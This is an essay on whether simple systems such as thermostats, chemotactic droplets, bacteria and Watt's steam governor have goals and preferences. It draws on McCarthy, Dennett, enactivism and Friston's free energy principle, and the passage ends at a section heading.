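The position of the contact looks like a good candidate for an inner state that represents a goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that switches the heat on a degree below its setting and off a degree above. He ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK). He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

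McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe mental states such as beliefs to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He considered ascribing beliefs to a thermostat legitimate but only modestly useful, and admitted that he was partly trying to provoke. He ascribed no beliefs to stones because he preferred the simplest ascription that accounts for what a thing does.

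He used these terms to diagnose a fault in his own central heating. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. The mental terms helped to distinguish the possible faults, since a false belief would have meant a bad sensor and a failed attempt meant a bad valve. The same terms apply to thermostats that are built quite differently.

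The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three. Searle called this his favourite example of exaggerated claims for the computer, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. He objected that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory of mind that credits both with beliefs must be wrong. In his best-known argument, someone who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and convinces outsiders that they understand the language. A thermostat likewise switches at the right moments without understanding what cold is.

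McCarthy had already conceded that we need not say a thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the device's. So he and Searle disagreed less about thermostats than about whether anything can have beliefs without understanding.

A preference may not require understanding, but it does require a ranking of outcomes, and a thermostat contains very little of one. The heater is on at both 15 and 17 degrees, so nothing in the device makes 17 better than 15. The device also gives no basis for saying whether it would prefer 18 degrees for certain or an even chance of 16 and 20. Observers who say that it prefers a temperature more the closer it is to 20 have supplied most of that ranking themselves.

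### The lectern and the water tank

Dennett was more willing than Searle to attribute beliefs to simple things, but he saw that there had to be a limit. He pointed out that one could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and Dennett had chosen the belief and the desire to fit.

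Like utility functions, beliefs and goals can be attributed very widely. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) showed that, within their mathematical framework, any deterministic system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals that make its behaviour the only ideal choice. One such interpretation is that the system believes any other behaviour would leave it no hope of success. McGregor, timorl and Virgo suspect that this interpretation would rarely, if ever, explain anything.

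The claim that a thermostat wants the room at 20 is more informative than the claim about the lectern. Someone who has never seen the inside of a thermostat can use it to predict that the heater will run longer on a cold night. An engineer can make the same predictions from the bending of the strip. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes that an explanation by goals is justified only if it unites cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and probably no one chemical explanation covers them all. In a thermostat, the bending strip covers every case. An explanation by goals does unite thermostats of different designs, which gives a shopper a reason to use it, but this does not show that it is needed to explain any one thermostat.

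Dennett also asked what the thermostat's supposed beliefs are about. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it would be safer to say only that it can believe the A is too F, and that it should do K if it wants the A to be more F. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and a valve, or the speed of a train if they connected it differently again.

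Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear through which they can complain of the cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. Eventually only one interpretation fits in practice, though others remain possible in principle, and at that point he would say that the device has beliefs about heat and about that particular room.

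This partly answers the charge of projection. The fewer interpretations a device leaves open, the less the observer has to supply, and anyone can check how many remain by trying to connect the device to a water tank. But while Dennett's additions settle what the device's states are about, they don't settle whose goal it is pursuing, since a heating system that buys its own fuel may still do so only for the people who live in the house.

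### Whose goal it is

The owner set the dial to 20 because she likes a warm room. If she had set it to 17, the thermostat would have kept the room at 17 just as well. So it is natural to say that the preference is hers, and that anyone who attributes it to the thermostat is projecting it.

McGregor and his colleagues report that some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while Hans Jonas in 1953 and Fred Dretske in 1999 held that they only behave, in some ways, as if they were. Jonas objected that the cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one. Dretske argued that a thermostat's strip controls the heater because an engineer connected them, knowing that the strip bends with the temperature, so the explanation depends on what the engineer knew and wanted. In an animal that learns, Dretske thought, an inner state can come to control behaviour because of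 what it indicates, without an engineer.

Bedau came to a related view after rejecting Nagel's conditions. He argued that pendulums are not goal-directed because their behaviour lacks value, since nothing need benefit from their coming to rest. If a marble in a bowl served as a creature's organ of balance, it would be part of a goal-directed system, even though it rolled exactly as before. By this standard, a thermostat has a goal because it benefits the people in the house. But it keeps correcting its error when the house is empty, which suggests that the benefit is relevant to whose goal it is rather than whether it has one.

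Control theorists reply that the owner and the thermostat have different goals. They define a goal as a variable that a feedback loop controls, together with the value at which the loop holds it. They say that control theory explains goals without showing that there are none, just as optics does for rainbows. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that living organisms are themselves collections of negative feedback systems, and that they control their own perceptual input.

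If a lamp under the thermostat warms the strip by 3 degrees, the strip stays at about 20 and the rest of the room at about 17. The owner is cold, but the thermostat registers no error. Nobody wanted a warm strip in a cold room, so the thermostat's goal can't simply be the owner's wish. Attributing a goal to the thermostat in the control theorist's sense is therefore not projection, although "the room at 20 degrees" is the wrong goal to attribute.

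The owner's choice of the number doesn't by itself show that the thermostat has no preference. A child may get a taste for spicy food from her parents' cooking, and the taste is still hers. But unlike the child, the thermostat has nothing at stake. If the owner turns the dial down to 5, the device works as well in the cold house as it did in the warm one. Barandiaran and Rama require a system with genuine goals to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action to disturbances, and end it in a meaningful way, by acknowledging success or giving up. A thermostat arguably does a crude version of each, but it fails their test of self-maintenance, since keeping a room at 20 degrees does nothing to maintain the thermostat.

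### The blue-minimizing robot

The lamp shows that an ascription can fit a device well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones. An online thought experiment extends this point with a "blue-minimizing robot" that has a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward, scans its surroundings, and fires wherever the blue component of the image exceeds a threshold. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

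Suppose someone puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector would remove the blue. It also does nothing to stop someone from fitting it with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, and once the lens is on, it shoots at yellow things. One reader noticed that the description was wrong even in ordinary conditions, because white surfaces also have a high blue component, so the robot would fire at white walls too.

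"The Blue-Minimizing Robot" concludes that the robot doesn't minimise anything and only carries out its program. A defender of control theory replied that the robot controls the number of blue objects, with a target of zero, and is still a control system when it meets disturbances it can't overcome. By the same reasoning, a thermostat still has its goal when it is −15 outside and the heating can't keep up. The essay's author pointed out that nothing in the robot's program corresponds to the number of blue objects, since the program contains only a rule linking a stimulus to a response.

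A thermostat taken off the wall also just follows a rule, closing its switch when the strip is cold and opening it when the strip is warm. On the wall, each response changes the next stimulus, because the heater warms the strip. The robot's shots also change its next stimulus if they destroy what it sees, but not if they pass through a hologram. The feedback loop therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the device. Unlike the robot, though, the thermostat has a set point for the quantity that its actions change.

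It can still fail as badly as the robot. If an electrician reverses the connections, the heater will come on when the strip is warm and go off when it is cold. If it is 5 degrees outside and the room starts at 22, the room will then heat up towards 35. No part of the thermostat will detect the mistake, but the owner will notice because she can feel the heat without looking at the dial. She can open a window, turn off the heater by hand or call the electrician back, and if one of these fails, she can try another.

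## How a bacterium differs from a droplet that follows a chemical gradient

A thermostat loses nothing if the house stays cold, but a bacterium that swims away from its food may starve. For this reason, some philosophers who deny that the thermostat has a goal of its own think the bacterium has one. The swimming alone is poor evidence for that view, because chemists have made oil droplets that move towards a chemical in much the same way.

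### A droplet in a maze

*Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010) described droplets that find the shortest path through a maze to a source of acid. *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (Adamatzky, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. The maze was about 16 millimetres square, with channels 1.4 millimetres wide. The chemists filled it with potassium hydroxide, a strong alkali, and put a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. After about 40 seconds, enough acid had spread to make the liquid more acidic towards the exit. They then placed a droplet about a millimetre across at the entrance. The droplet was a mixture of a fatty acid and either mineral oil or the solvent dichloromethane.

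Differences in surface tension move the droplet. In alkali, the fatty acid molecules lose a proton, which makes them lower the liquid's surface tension. Nearer the exit, more of them keep their protons, so the tension is higher. Liquid at the surface flows from low tension to high, and this Marangoni flow carries the droplet towards the acid. According to Chemistry World's *Molecules replace mice in mazes*, droplets sometimes went the wrong way but still ended up finding the shortest path. Dichloromethane droplets were faster than mineral oil droplets but made more mistakes. The American Chemical Society's press release, *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze (w/ Video)* (2010), called them "oil droplets with a brain".

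Most of the pathfinding that seems to need a brain happens as the acid spreads through the maze, before the droplet goes in. Suppose two routes lead from a junction to the exit, one 10 millimetres long and the other 20. The acidity changes by the same amount along both, so it changes twice as steeply along the shorter one. Once the acid has settled, the acidity hardly changes along a dead end. Adamatzky compares this to a 1961 pathfinding algorithm that numbers every square of a maze by its distance from the exit, then moves from the entrance to ever lower numbers. In the droplet's maze, the acidity at each point takes the place of these numbers.

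Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, showed that dye powder can get through the maze without a droplet. They dissolved the fatty acid in the alkali and sprinkled the powder at the entrance. The dye has no chemistry that could propel it, but the flow carried it along the shortest path in about ten seconds, or a minute in a maze copied from the streets of central Budapest. Reynolds (2010), in *Maze-solving by chemotaxis*, found in simulations that anything drawn up a chemical gradient will take the shortest route, whatever the shape of the maze, and compared the droplets with parasitic worms that find plant roots through the pores in soil. Getting through the maze is therefore no sign of intelligence in a droplet, and only a weak sign of it in a worm.

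### Runs and tumbles

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* cannot steer. Its six to eight rotating filaments form a bundle and push it forward when they turn one way, and fly apart when they turn the other way. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the cell typically swims fairly straight for about a second, covering 35 micrometres, then tumbles for a tenth of a second and sets off in a new direction, which in a thin liquid is on average 68 degrees from the old one. If no chemical attracts or repels it, it wanders at random.

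If the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the cell tumbles less, so its runs last longer when they happen to point up the gradient. Even a small difference in run length moves the cell towards the attractant. Suppose a cell moves back and forth along a line at 30 micrometres a second, with runs of 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it. Allowing for the time spent tumbling, it moves up the gradient at about 5.6 micrometres a second, or two centimetres an hour.

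*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains the chemistry. When receptors in the cell's outer layers bind the attractant, they inhibit an enzyme, CheA. CheA attaches phosphate to a protein, CheY, which then makes the cell tumble, so more attractant means less tumbling. Two other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, which gradually cancels the attractant's effect. The number of methyl groups lags behind changes in concentration, so it serves as a record of what the concentration was a few seconds ago.

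In an experiment reported in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) suddenly moved bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so that the concentration changed over time but not across space. When the concentration fell, the bacteria tumbled. When it rose, they swam unusually smoothly, although their swimming had not caused the rise and no direction led to a higher concentration. The maze droplet can't make this kind of mistake, because it has no record of past acidity to compare with the present.

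Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the record goes. The cells give the concentration over the past second a positive weight and the concentration over the three seconds before it a negative one, and respond to the difference. If the concentration in four successive seconds is 100, 101, 102 and 103 units, the last is 2 above the average of the first three, so the cell tumbles less. At a steady 1,000 units the difference is zero, and the cell tumbles as usual. According to the paper, mutants that lack the two tagging enzymes still respond to the past second but don't make this comparison.

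*Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* notes that the rate of tumbling depends only on differences over the memory's span, not on the absolute level. The bacterium's steering chemistry ranks rising levels above falling ones, so an observer who says that the bacterium prefers 1,000 units to 100 is crediting it with a ranking that the chemistry doesn't contain.

### Free energy and death

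*Droplets* (Hanczyc, 2014) compares maze-solving droplets to a ball rolling down a hill. Such a droplet moves to the lowest-energy state available and then stops, unless someone supplies another gradient. Its movement is part of the process by which the acid and alkali approach equilibrium.

A living bacterium swims using energy from its food, whereas the chemical gradient pushes the droplet along. A dead bacterium in a sugar gradient would drift at random, but a speck of dye put in the droplet's place can still reach the exit. BioNumbers' *Minimum speed required to compensate for rotation from Brownian motion* quotes a calculation that swimming takes only a small fraction of the cell's total energy use.

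Suppose someone seals a bacterium in a warm flask with sugar and oxygen. The free energy of the whole flask falls as the cell feeds, and it is lowest when the sugar is gone and the cell has died and decayed. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) cites an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell is alive. While it lives, the cell keeps its own free energy high by using up free energy from the sugar.

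The free-energy minimum is therefore as poor a guide to what a bacterium seeks as it was to what a whale wants.

### Whether the goal is in the gradient

The biologist Daniel McShea locates goals outside the things that pursue them. On his view, a goal-directed thing is a small thing moving within a larger field that guides it. When a bacterium strays from its course up a sugar gradient, the gradient is still present where the bacterium ends up and can guide it back. This explains why such things recover from errors, without requiring the future to act on the present. It also seems to answer the charge that we project goals onto them, since anyone can measure a gradient.

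McShea's theory fits the droplet very well but the bacterium less well, because Macnab and Koshland's cells changed their swimming in a liquid that had no gradient. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider a mutant that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. The mutant and its normal neighbours are in the same field, so the field alone can't determine which end is the goal. McShea could reply that the field guides each cell according to the cell's own machinery. But then the machinery ranks the two ends, and the field only lets the cell act on that ranking.

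A droplet can also create the gradient it responds to. Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, built a maze with 17 junctions and put no chemical at the exit. Their droplets, about 4 millimetres across, release a polymer that lowers the surface tension of the water, and they move away from higher concentrations of it. At a junction, the polymer builds up in the dead end and spreads out along the open path, so the droplet turns towards the open path. On average, a droplet took the open path at about 80% of junctions. If the turns were independent, it would take the open path at all 17 junctions about 2% of the time, whereas turning at random would achieve this once in 131,072 attempts. In an experiment with 60 droplets, the average time to the exit was a little over five minutes.

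Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "automated decision-making", but they explain that the droplet processes no information and responds directly to physical forces on its surface. Any record of where the droplet has been is in the water. If someone replaced the water at a junction, the droplet would have nothing to respond to until it released more polymer. But a bacterium in fresh liquid still has the tags on its receptors.

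### How far down goals go

The biologist Michael Levin holds that goals come in degrees, on a scale that runs from people through cells and tissues down to simple matter, with particles that obey least-action laws near the bottom. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), his work is valuable mainly as a method, in which researchers map what each system can do instead of defending a boundary between things with minds and things without. Using this method doesn't commit them to finding a mind in everything that adapts.

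In 2025, Levin and colleagues applied the method to sorting algorithms, the short programs that put a list of numbers in order. They had each number move according to its neighbours, and made some numbers unable to move. The list sometimes became less orderly for a while and then more orderly than before, much as a dog goes round a fence by first moving away from its food. Nobody had written this surprising ability into the rules. But the rules compare each number only with others nearby, and nothing in the program compares one state of the whole list with another, so if the list has a preference for order, it is not guided by a ranking of lists.

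The extension to particles is weaker still, since a planet's action isn't even least over eighteen months, and no part of the planet compares paths. Some things can also entirely lack a quality that comes in degrees, as a pebble lacks wealth. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the view stated in its title, which is opposed to a scale of real goals. Even Cool and colleagues, who favour a continuum, leave open whether the shape of a system's basin of attraction can provide a general measure of goal-directedness.

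### Scrambling a system's information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a way to measure how much of a system's information about its surroundings helps keep it in existence. The measure is meant to apply to a rock, a hurricane or a cell. Their method is to let the system run for some time and record how well it lasts, then run it again after scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings, leaving each otherwise unchanged. If the system lasts less well the second time, the information had value for it.

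For example, rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be in much the same condition an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food will often starve if they are moved to random forests. The rocks and hurricanes score close to zero, and the birds score high.

In their worked example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent has a record of the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It moves towards the food and eats once it is within one place of it. If the food is in any of the middle three places, the agent can eat at once, so recording which of the three it is makes no difference, and only 1.37 bits affect survival. If the record is completely scrambled, the agent heads for a random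 place and misses the food 24% of the time. A dead agent could be in any of an enormous number of states, so this risk raises the agent's entropy by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information it started with.

A mutant bacterium that swims away from food gets a negative score because it would survive longer if its information were scrambled. The measure therefore allows for a system being wrong in a way that harms it, which no account of a planet's orbit could do.

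Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as their yardstick for survival because a system that could be in any of a vast number of states is unlikely to be in one of the few that are alive. Distance from equilibrium might seem the more natural choice. If p gives the probabilities of a system's states and π gives their probabilities at equilibrium, that distance is

D = Σ p ln(p/π),

and kT times D is the most work one could extract by letting the system settle. But a liquid between a hot plate and a cold one has no equilibrium to settle into while both plates stay in place, so π doesn't exist and D is undefined. Living things are open to their surroundings too, and can raise the same difficulty. Low entropy is always defined, but it is a loose standard. A human being and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros could count as having survived.

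A bacterium acquires information about where the sugar is as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information that a system acquires during the run instead of the information it had at the start. The maze droplet may score above zero on this version of the measure. Hanczyc reports that droplets of dichloromethane and the same fatty acid divide repeatedly in strongly alkaline water until they are only nanometres across. If a droplet stays whole for longer near the acid, scrambling its response to the gradient would shorten its existence, and the information it acquired would count as meaningful. So a positive score doesn't guarantee that a system contains anything like the bacterium's record of the past.

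### Having something at stake

Enactivists, who hold that mind grows out of the way living things sustain themselves, look at how a system is organised. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) sets out two conditions, autonomy and adaptivity. Autonomy requires a network of processes in which each enables and depends on others, so that the whole would break down if they stopped supporting each other. In a bacterium, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and the enzymes make more membrane. Adaptivity requires the system to regulate its interactions with its surroundings to avoid conditions that would destroy it. If a system meets both conditions, things can go well or badly for it, by a standard that Kiverstein and colleagues hold doesn't depend on an observer. Chemotaxis is their classic example.

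Others make similar distinctions. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) reports an earlier proposal, by Barandiaran and others, that a minimal agent makes itself a distinct individual, plays a larger part than its surroundings in their exchanges, and acts according to norms. Bacteria meet these criteria. The criteria for minimal cognition in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) include keeping vital conditions within bounds and changing in response to past encounters. The tags on a bacterium's receptors are such a change, though they last only seconds.

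A candle flame arguably meets the enactivists' first condition, autonomy. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. If any of these processes stops, so do the others. If autonomy were enough, the flame would have something at stake, but it lacks adaptivity. When the wax runs low, the flame burns as before until it goes out, while a bacterium in thinning sugar starts to tumble and tries new directions. A hurricane over cooling water also lacks adaptivity.

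Some droplets are harder to exclude. Hanczyc describes a nitrobenzene droplet that contains its own fuel, oleic anhydride. The fuel reacts with water at the droplet's surface and produces a substance that lowers surface tension. The resulting flow carries the droplet away from its waste for minutes or hours. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* explains that the droplet tends to move to where the reaction runs fastest, and some researchers suggest that this helps keep it far from equilibrium.

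An enactivist can point out that the droplet doesn't make its own oil or fuel, so it sustains a reaction but doesn't produce itself. It may even shorten the time it can keep moving, because it carries limited fuel and a faster reaction uses that up sooner. But Hanczyc also describes droplets that carry a catalyst and take their fuel from the water, and these could in principle keep moving for as long as fuel arrived and waste was removed. If such a droplet also moved towards its fuel, enactivists would have to accept that it has a rudimentary norm or explain why making one's own parts matters so much. A gradual boundary between chemistry and life would not refute them, because life presumably began somewhere within it.

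### Whether survival is the observer's yardstick

Some bacteria also destroy themselves when a virus infects them, which stops the virus from multiplying and reaching their relatives. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms, information that a virus has arrived has negative value for the infected cell, just as information about the direction of food does for the mutant that swims the wrong way. An account based on evolution would distinguish the two cells, because natural selection favoured the suicide, whereas the mutant is defective. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set that account aside because it depends on a system's history and applies only to things that have evolved. One could keep survival as the standard by treating the colony as the system, but then whether the information has negative value would depend on where the observer draws the boundary.

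A person on hunger strike refuses food because she prefers some other outcome to staying alive, and observers aren't projecting that preference onto her. So a preference can't simply be whatever promotes survival, even if creatures with no tendency to survive would never have developed preferences.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the yardstick, the timescale and the boundary of the system. They defend survival as the yardstick on the grounds that it is defined for every physical system and that an agent needs to exist to achieve almost anything else. The second point also applies to the hunger striker, but it shows only that survival is a means to her goals.

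They also suggest that the yardstick might come from the system's own dynamics, specifically its attractors. But death is an attractor too, and a far more stable one. In their simulation, the chance of leaving the dead state is about one in 10³⁴. Stability therefore can't explain why the living state is the one that counts. To detect agents automatically, they propose searching for the boundary and timescale that give the highest score. This would remove some of the scientist's choices, but not the choice to favour the living state over the dead one.

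Barzegar and colleagues accept a role for the observer more readily. They define an agent as something that processes information by modelling its surroundings to prepare for further interaction. They hold that whether a thing can qualify depends on how it is described. An atom might count if a theory treats it as made of particles, but not if the theory treats it as a single unit.

A bacterium needs sugar to keep going, however anyone describes it, much as a flame needs oxygen. The claim that continuing is *good for* the cell goes further, and the enactivists have not shown that it follows from the cell's organisation alone.

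The chemistry that steers the bacterium supports a more modest claim, that the bacterium ranks a rising signal above a falling one. *E. coli* swims towards alpha-methylaspartate, which it can't digest, because the chemical binds to the same receptors as a nutrient. In a dish with no food, the bacteria will gather round it and go hungry. Judged by survival, this is a mistake, but their receptors, enzymes and tags have still produced the ranking, as they do with sugar, and it has guided the swimming. The ranking belongs to the bacterium in a way that no ranking belongs to the maze droplet, since a mutation in the tagging enzymes can abolish the comparison while the gradient stays the same. Survival helps to explain why bacteria have such receptors, but no part of the steering chemistry measures survival.

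## Whether a steam-engine governor has beliefs and preferences under the free energy principle

Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that a thing persists, and derives a sense in which it has beliefs about its surroundings and acts to bring about outcomes it prefers. In 2020, three researchers applied the principle to the spinning governor that James Watt used to regulate steam engines, a device few people credit with a mind. They could describe the governor mathematically as having beliefs, but concluded that these beliefs were an observer's rather than the governor's.

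### Beliefs behind a boundary

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from the question of what must be true of a thing that exists, in the sense of having characteristic states of its own. Such a thing must be distinct from its surroundings, so the paper divides the world into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside can influence, and active states, which the inside can influence. Inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states might be those of the membrane's surface, and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it.

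A submarine makes this easier to picture. Suppose its crew set out without charts. The ocean affects them only through their instruments, and they affect the ocean only through the propeller and rudder. If someone ashore has a complete record of the instruments and controls, finding out what the crew were thinking will tell her nothing more about the ocean. If μ stands for internal states, η for external ones, s for sensory ones and a for active ones, the condition is

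p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) p(η | s, a).

The inside can still carry information about the outside. If a sonar echo returns after two seconds, there is probably rock about 1.5 kilometres ahead, and the navigator has probably marked it on her plot. For each history of the blanket, Friston and colleagues pair the most probable internal history with the probabilities of the possible external histories. They read the internal history as encoding those probabilities, much as the navigator's mark encodes a belief about the rock. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) calls this pairing the synchronisation map. One could pair the height of the mercury in a thermometer with the air temperature in the same way, so a system needs very little to have a belief in this sense.

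From there it is a short step to free energy. Let q(η) be the probabilities that an internal history encodes. Variational free energy can then take the form

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s, a)] − ln p(s, a, μ).

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree. The other term, surprisal, is larger when the thing's own states are less probable. Friston and colleagues define q so that it equals p(η | s, a) on the most probable internal path. D is therefore zero there, and F equals the surprisal. The most probable path has the least surprisal by definition, so it also has the least free energy. The proof does not require any part of the thing to calculate F or compare paths.

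### Preferences as probable outcomes

In anything large enough for random fluctuations to average out, the most probable actions also minimise free energy. An action changes what the thing senses, so the thing will look as if it acts to make its sensations match its predictions. Friston and colleagues show that the surprisal of a course of action equals its expected cost minus the information it is expected to yield. The cost of a sensory outcome is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the overall probability that a thing of this kind has that sensation, so more probable outcomes have lower costs and count as preferred.

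Suppose a fish senses water 99% of the time and air 1% of the time. The surprisal (negative natural logarithm of the probability) is 0.01 for water and 4.6 for air. If one channel leads to water with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.5, their expected surprisals are 0.47 and 2.31, so a fish that minimised expected surprisal would take the first. An economist could describe the same fish by using the noisy chooser's formula in reverse to derive utilities from the probabilities, which gives water a utility 4.6 higher than that of air.

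A creature may not want what usually happens to it. If someone has slept badly every night for ten years, sleepless nights are among her characteristic states, and on a literal reading of the free energy principle she would prefer them to a good night's sleep. A defender can reasonably answer that the relevant probabilities come from a model in which good sleep is normal, perhaps one supplied by evolution, rather than from her own history. But then her history is no longer evidence of what the model contains, and the defender needs other evidence.

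The same answer deals with the old puzzle of why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark, silent room. Such a room is surprising to an animal whose model gives food and company a high probability. This answer works only because someone has put that high probability into the model.

People can also want what they do not expect, as when a farmer expects drought but wants rain. The theory might represent what she expects by the probabilities of outcomes given what she does, and what she wants by their overall probabilities. In the theorem, however, the overall probabilities are the average of those conditional probabilities over everything she might do. If nothing she does affects the weather, the two distributions are identical, so they cannot represent her as expecting drought and preferring rain. To represent her wish, a modeller has to add a separate distribution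 that favours rain. Calling that distribution an expectation is misleading, because the farmer would bet on drought.

### A ring between two springs

A simple mechanical case shows how little is needed for this language to fit. Suppose a ring slides along a ruler. A spring with a stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre pulls it towards the 20-centimetre mark, and a weaker one, with a stiffness of 1, pulls it towards the 30-centimetre mark. The ring settles at 22.5, where each spring pulls with a force of 7.5 newtons. With the ring at μ, the energy stored in the springs is

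½[3(μ − 20)² + (μ − 30)²].

Suppose someone thinks a room is at about 20 degrees, and a cheap thermometer reads 30. She represents her initial opinion, or prior, and the reading by bell curves (Gaussian distributions). Her confidence in each is its precision, the inverse of the curve's variance. If the precisions are 3 for the prior and 1 for the reading, the variational free energy of an estimate μ is the same expression as before, apart from a constant, and her best estimate is 22.5 degrees. The strong spring's rest length corresponds to her prior, and its stiffness to her confidence in that prior. Tripling the stiffness to 9 would move the ring to 21, just as tripling her confidence in the prior would move her estimate to 21 degrees.

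The ring's position gives only the ratio of the two confidences, since values of 300 and 100 would also put it at 22.5. A physicist could set their absolute values from the ring's slight thermal trembling, but the strong spring's confidence would then correspond to an uncertainty of only about four trillionths of a metre around its mark.

If someone unlocks the far end of the weak spring so that it can slide, the strong spring pulls the ring back to 20 and the weak spring's far end follows. The energy falls to zero because the "reading" has changed to fit the prior. In active inference, the theory of perception and action built on Friston's principle, this counts as action, and 20 is now the preferred position. The strong spring's rest length therefore counts as a belief while the weak spring's far end is locked and as a preference once that end can slide, although the strong spring has not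 changed.

### The governor's model of its engine

Watt's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which hang from a vertical spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then narrows the steam valve, and the engine slows. Let ψ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, G the torque of the load, and I the flywheel's moment of inertia, which is its resistance to changes in speed. If k relates the arm angle to the torque from the steam, then

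I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G.

The speed is steady when the arms are at the angle ψ₀, where cos ψ₀ = G/k. Arms of length l stay at ψ₀ only if the square of the spindle's angular speed is g/(l cos ψ₀), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With 30-centimetre arms and a load of k/2, the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns 77 times a minute. If the mill owner disconnects some looms and the load falls by a fifth, the arms settle at 66 degrees and the spindle turns 86 times a minute. The governor limits changes in the engine's speed but doesn't keep it constant.

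In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made Watt's governor a standard example of control without computation. A computer doing the same job might measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. The governor has no such steps, because its arms and the engine influence each other continuously. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) therefore used it in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* to examine what follows when a theory of prediction fits a device that seems to predict nothing.

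They gave the governor a model of the engine in which the arm angle is the governor's observation:

ψ = x + z,

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.

Here x is a hidden state of the engine that produces the observed angle, z is the error in the observation, and w stands for random disturbances. In this model x returns to ψ₀ at a rate α, so ψ₀ is the angle that the model treats as most probable. If z and w follow bell curves, the variational free energy of an estimate μ is approximately

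F = ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²] + constant,

where π_z and π_w are the precisions of z and w, and μ′ is the estimated rate of change of x. When μ′ is zero, this is the formula for the two springs. One pulls the estimate towards the observed angle with a stiffness of π_z, and the other pulls it towards ψ₀ with a stiffness of π_w α².

Suppose both precisions are 1, the arms stand at 70 degrees and ψ₀ is 60 degrees. If α is 0.1, the best estimate is 69.9 degrees, close to the observed angle. If α is 10, the best estimate is 60.1 degrees. Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large, so the estimate stays at ψ₀ wherever the arms are. A person who reasoned like this would be badly wrong about the arms. But the fixed false belief functions as a goal, because the estimate does not move towards the observation and only action can close the gap between them.

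The equation for the action a is then

da/dt = −π_z (∂ψ/∂a)(ψ − ψ₀).

Baltieri and colleagues set π_z equal to k/I, and ∂ψ/∂a, the effect of the action on the arm angle, equal to sin ψ₀. This gives

da/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀),

which is the equation that engineers already use for the engine's speed near its steady state, with a in place of ω. An engineer can get there in one line, by replacing cos ψ in the first equation with its straight-line approximation near ψ₀.

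### Whose predictions they are

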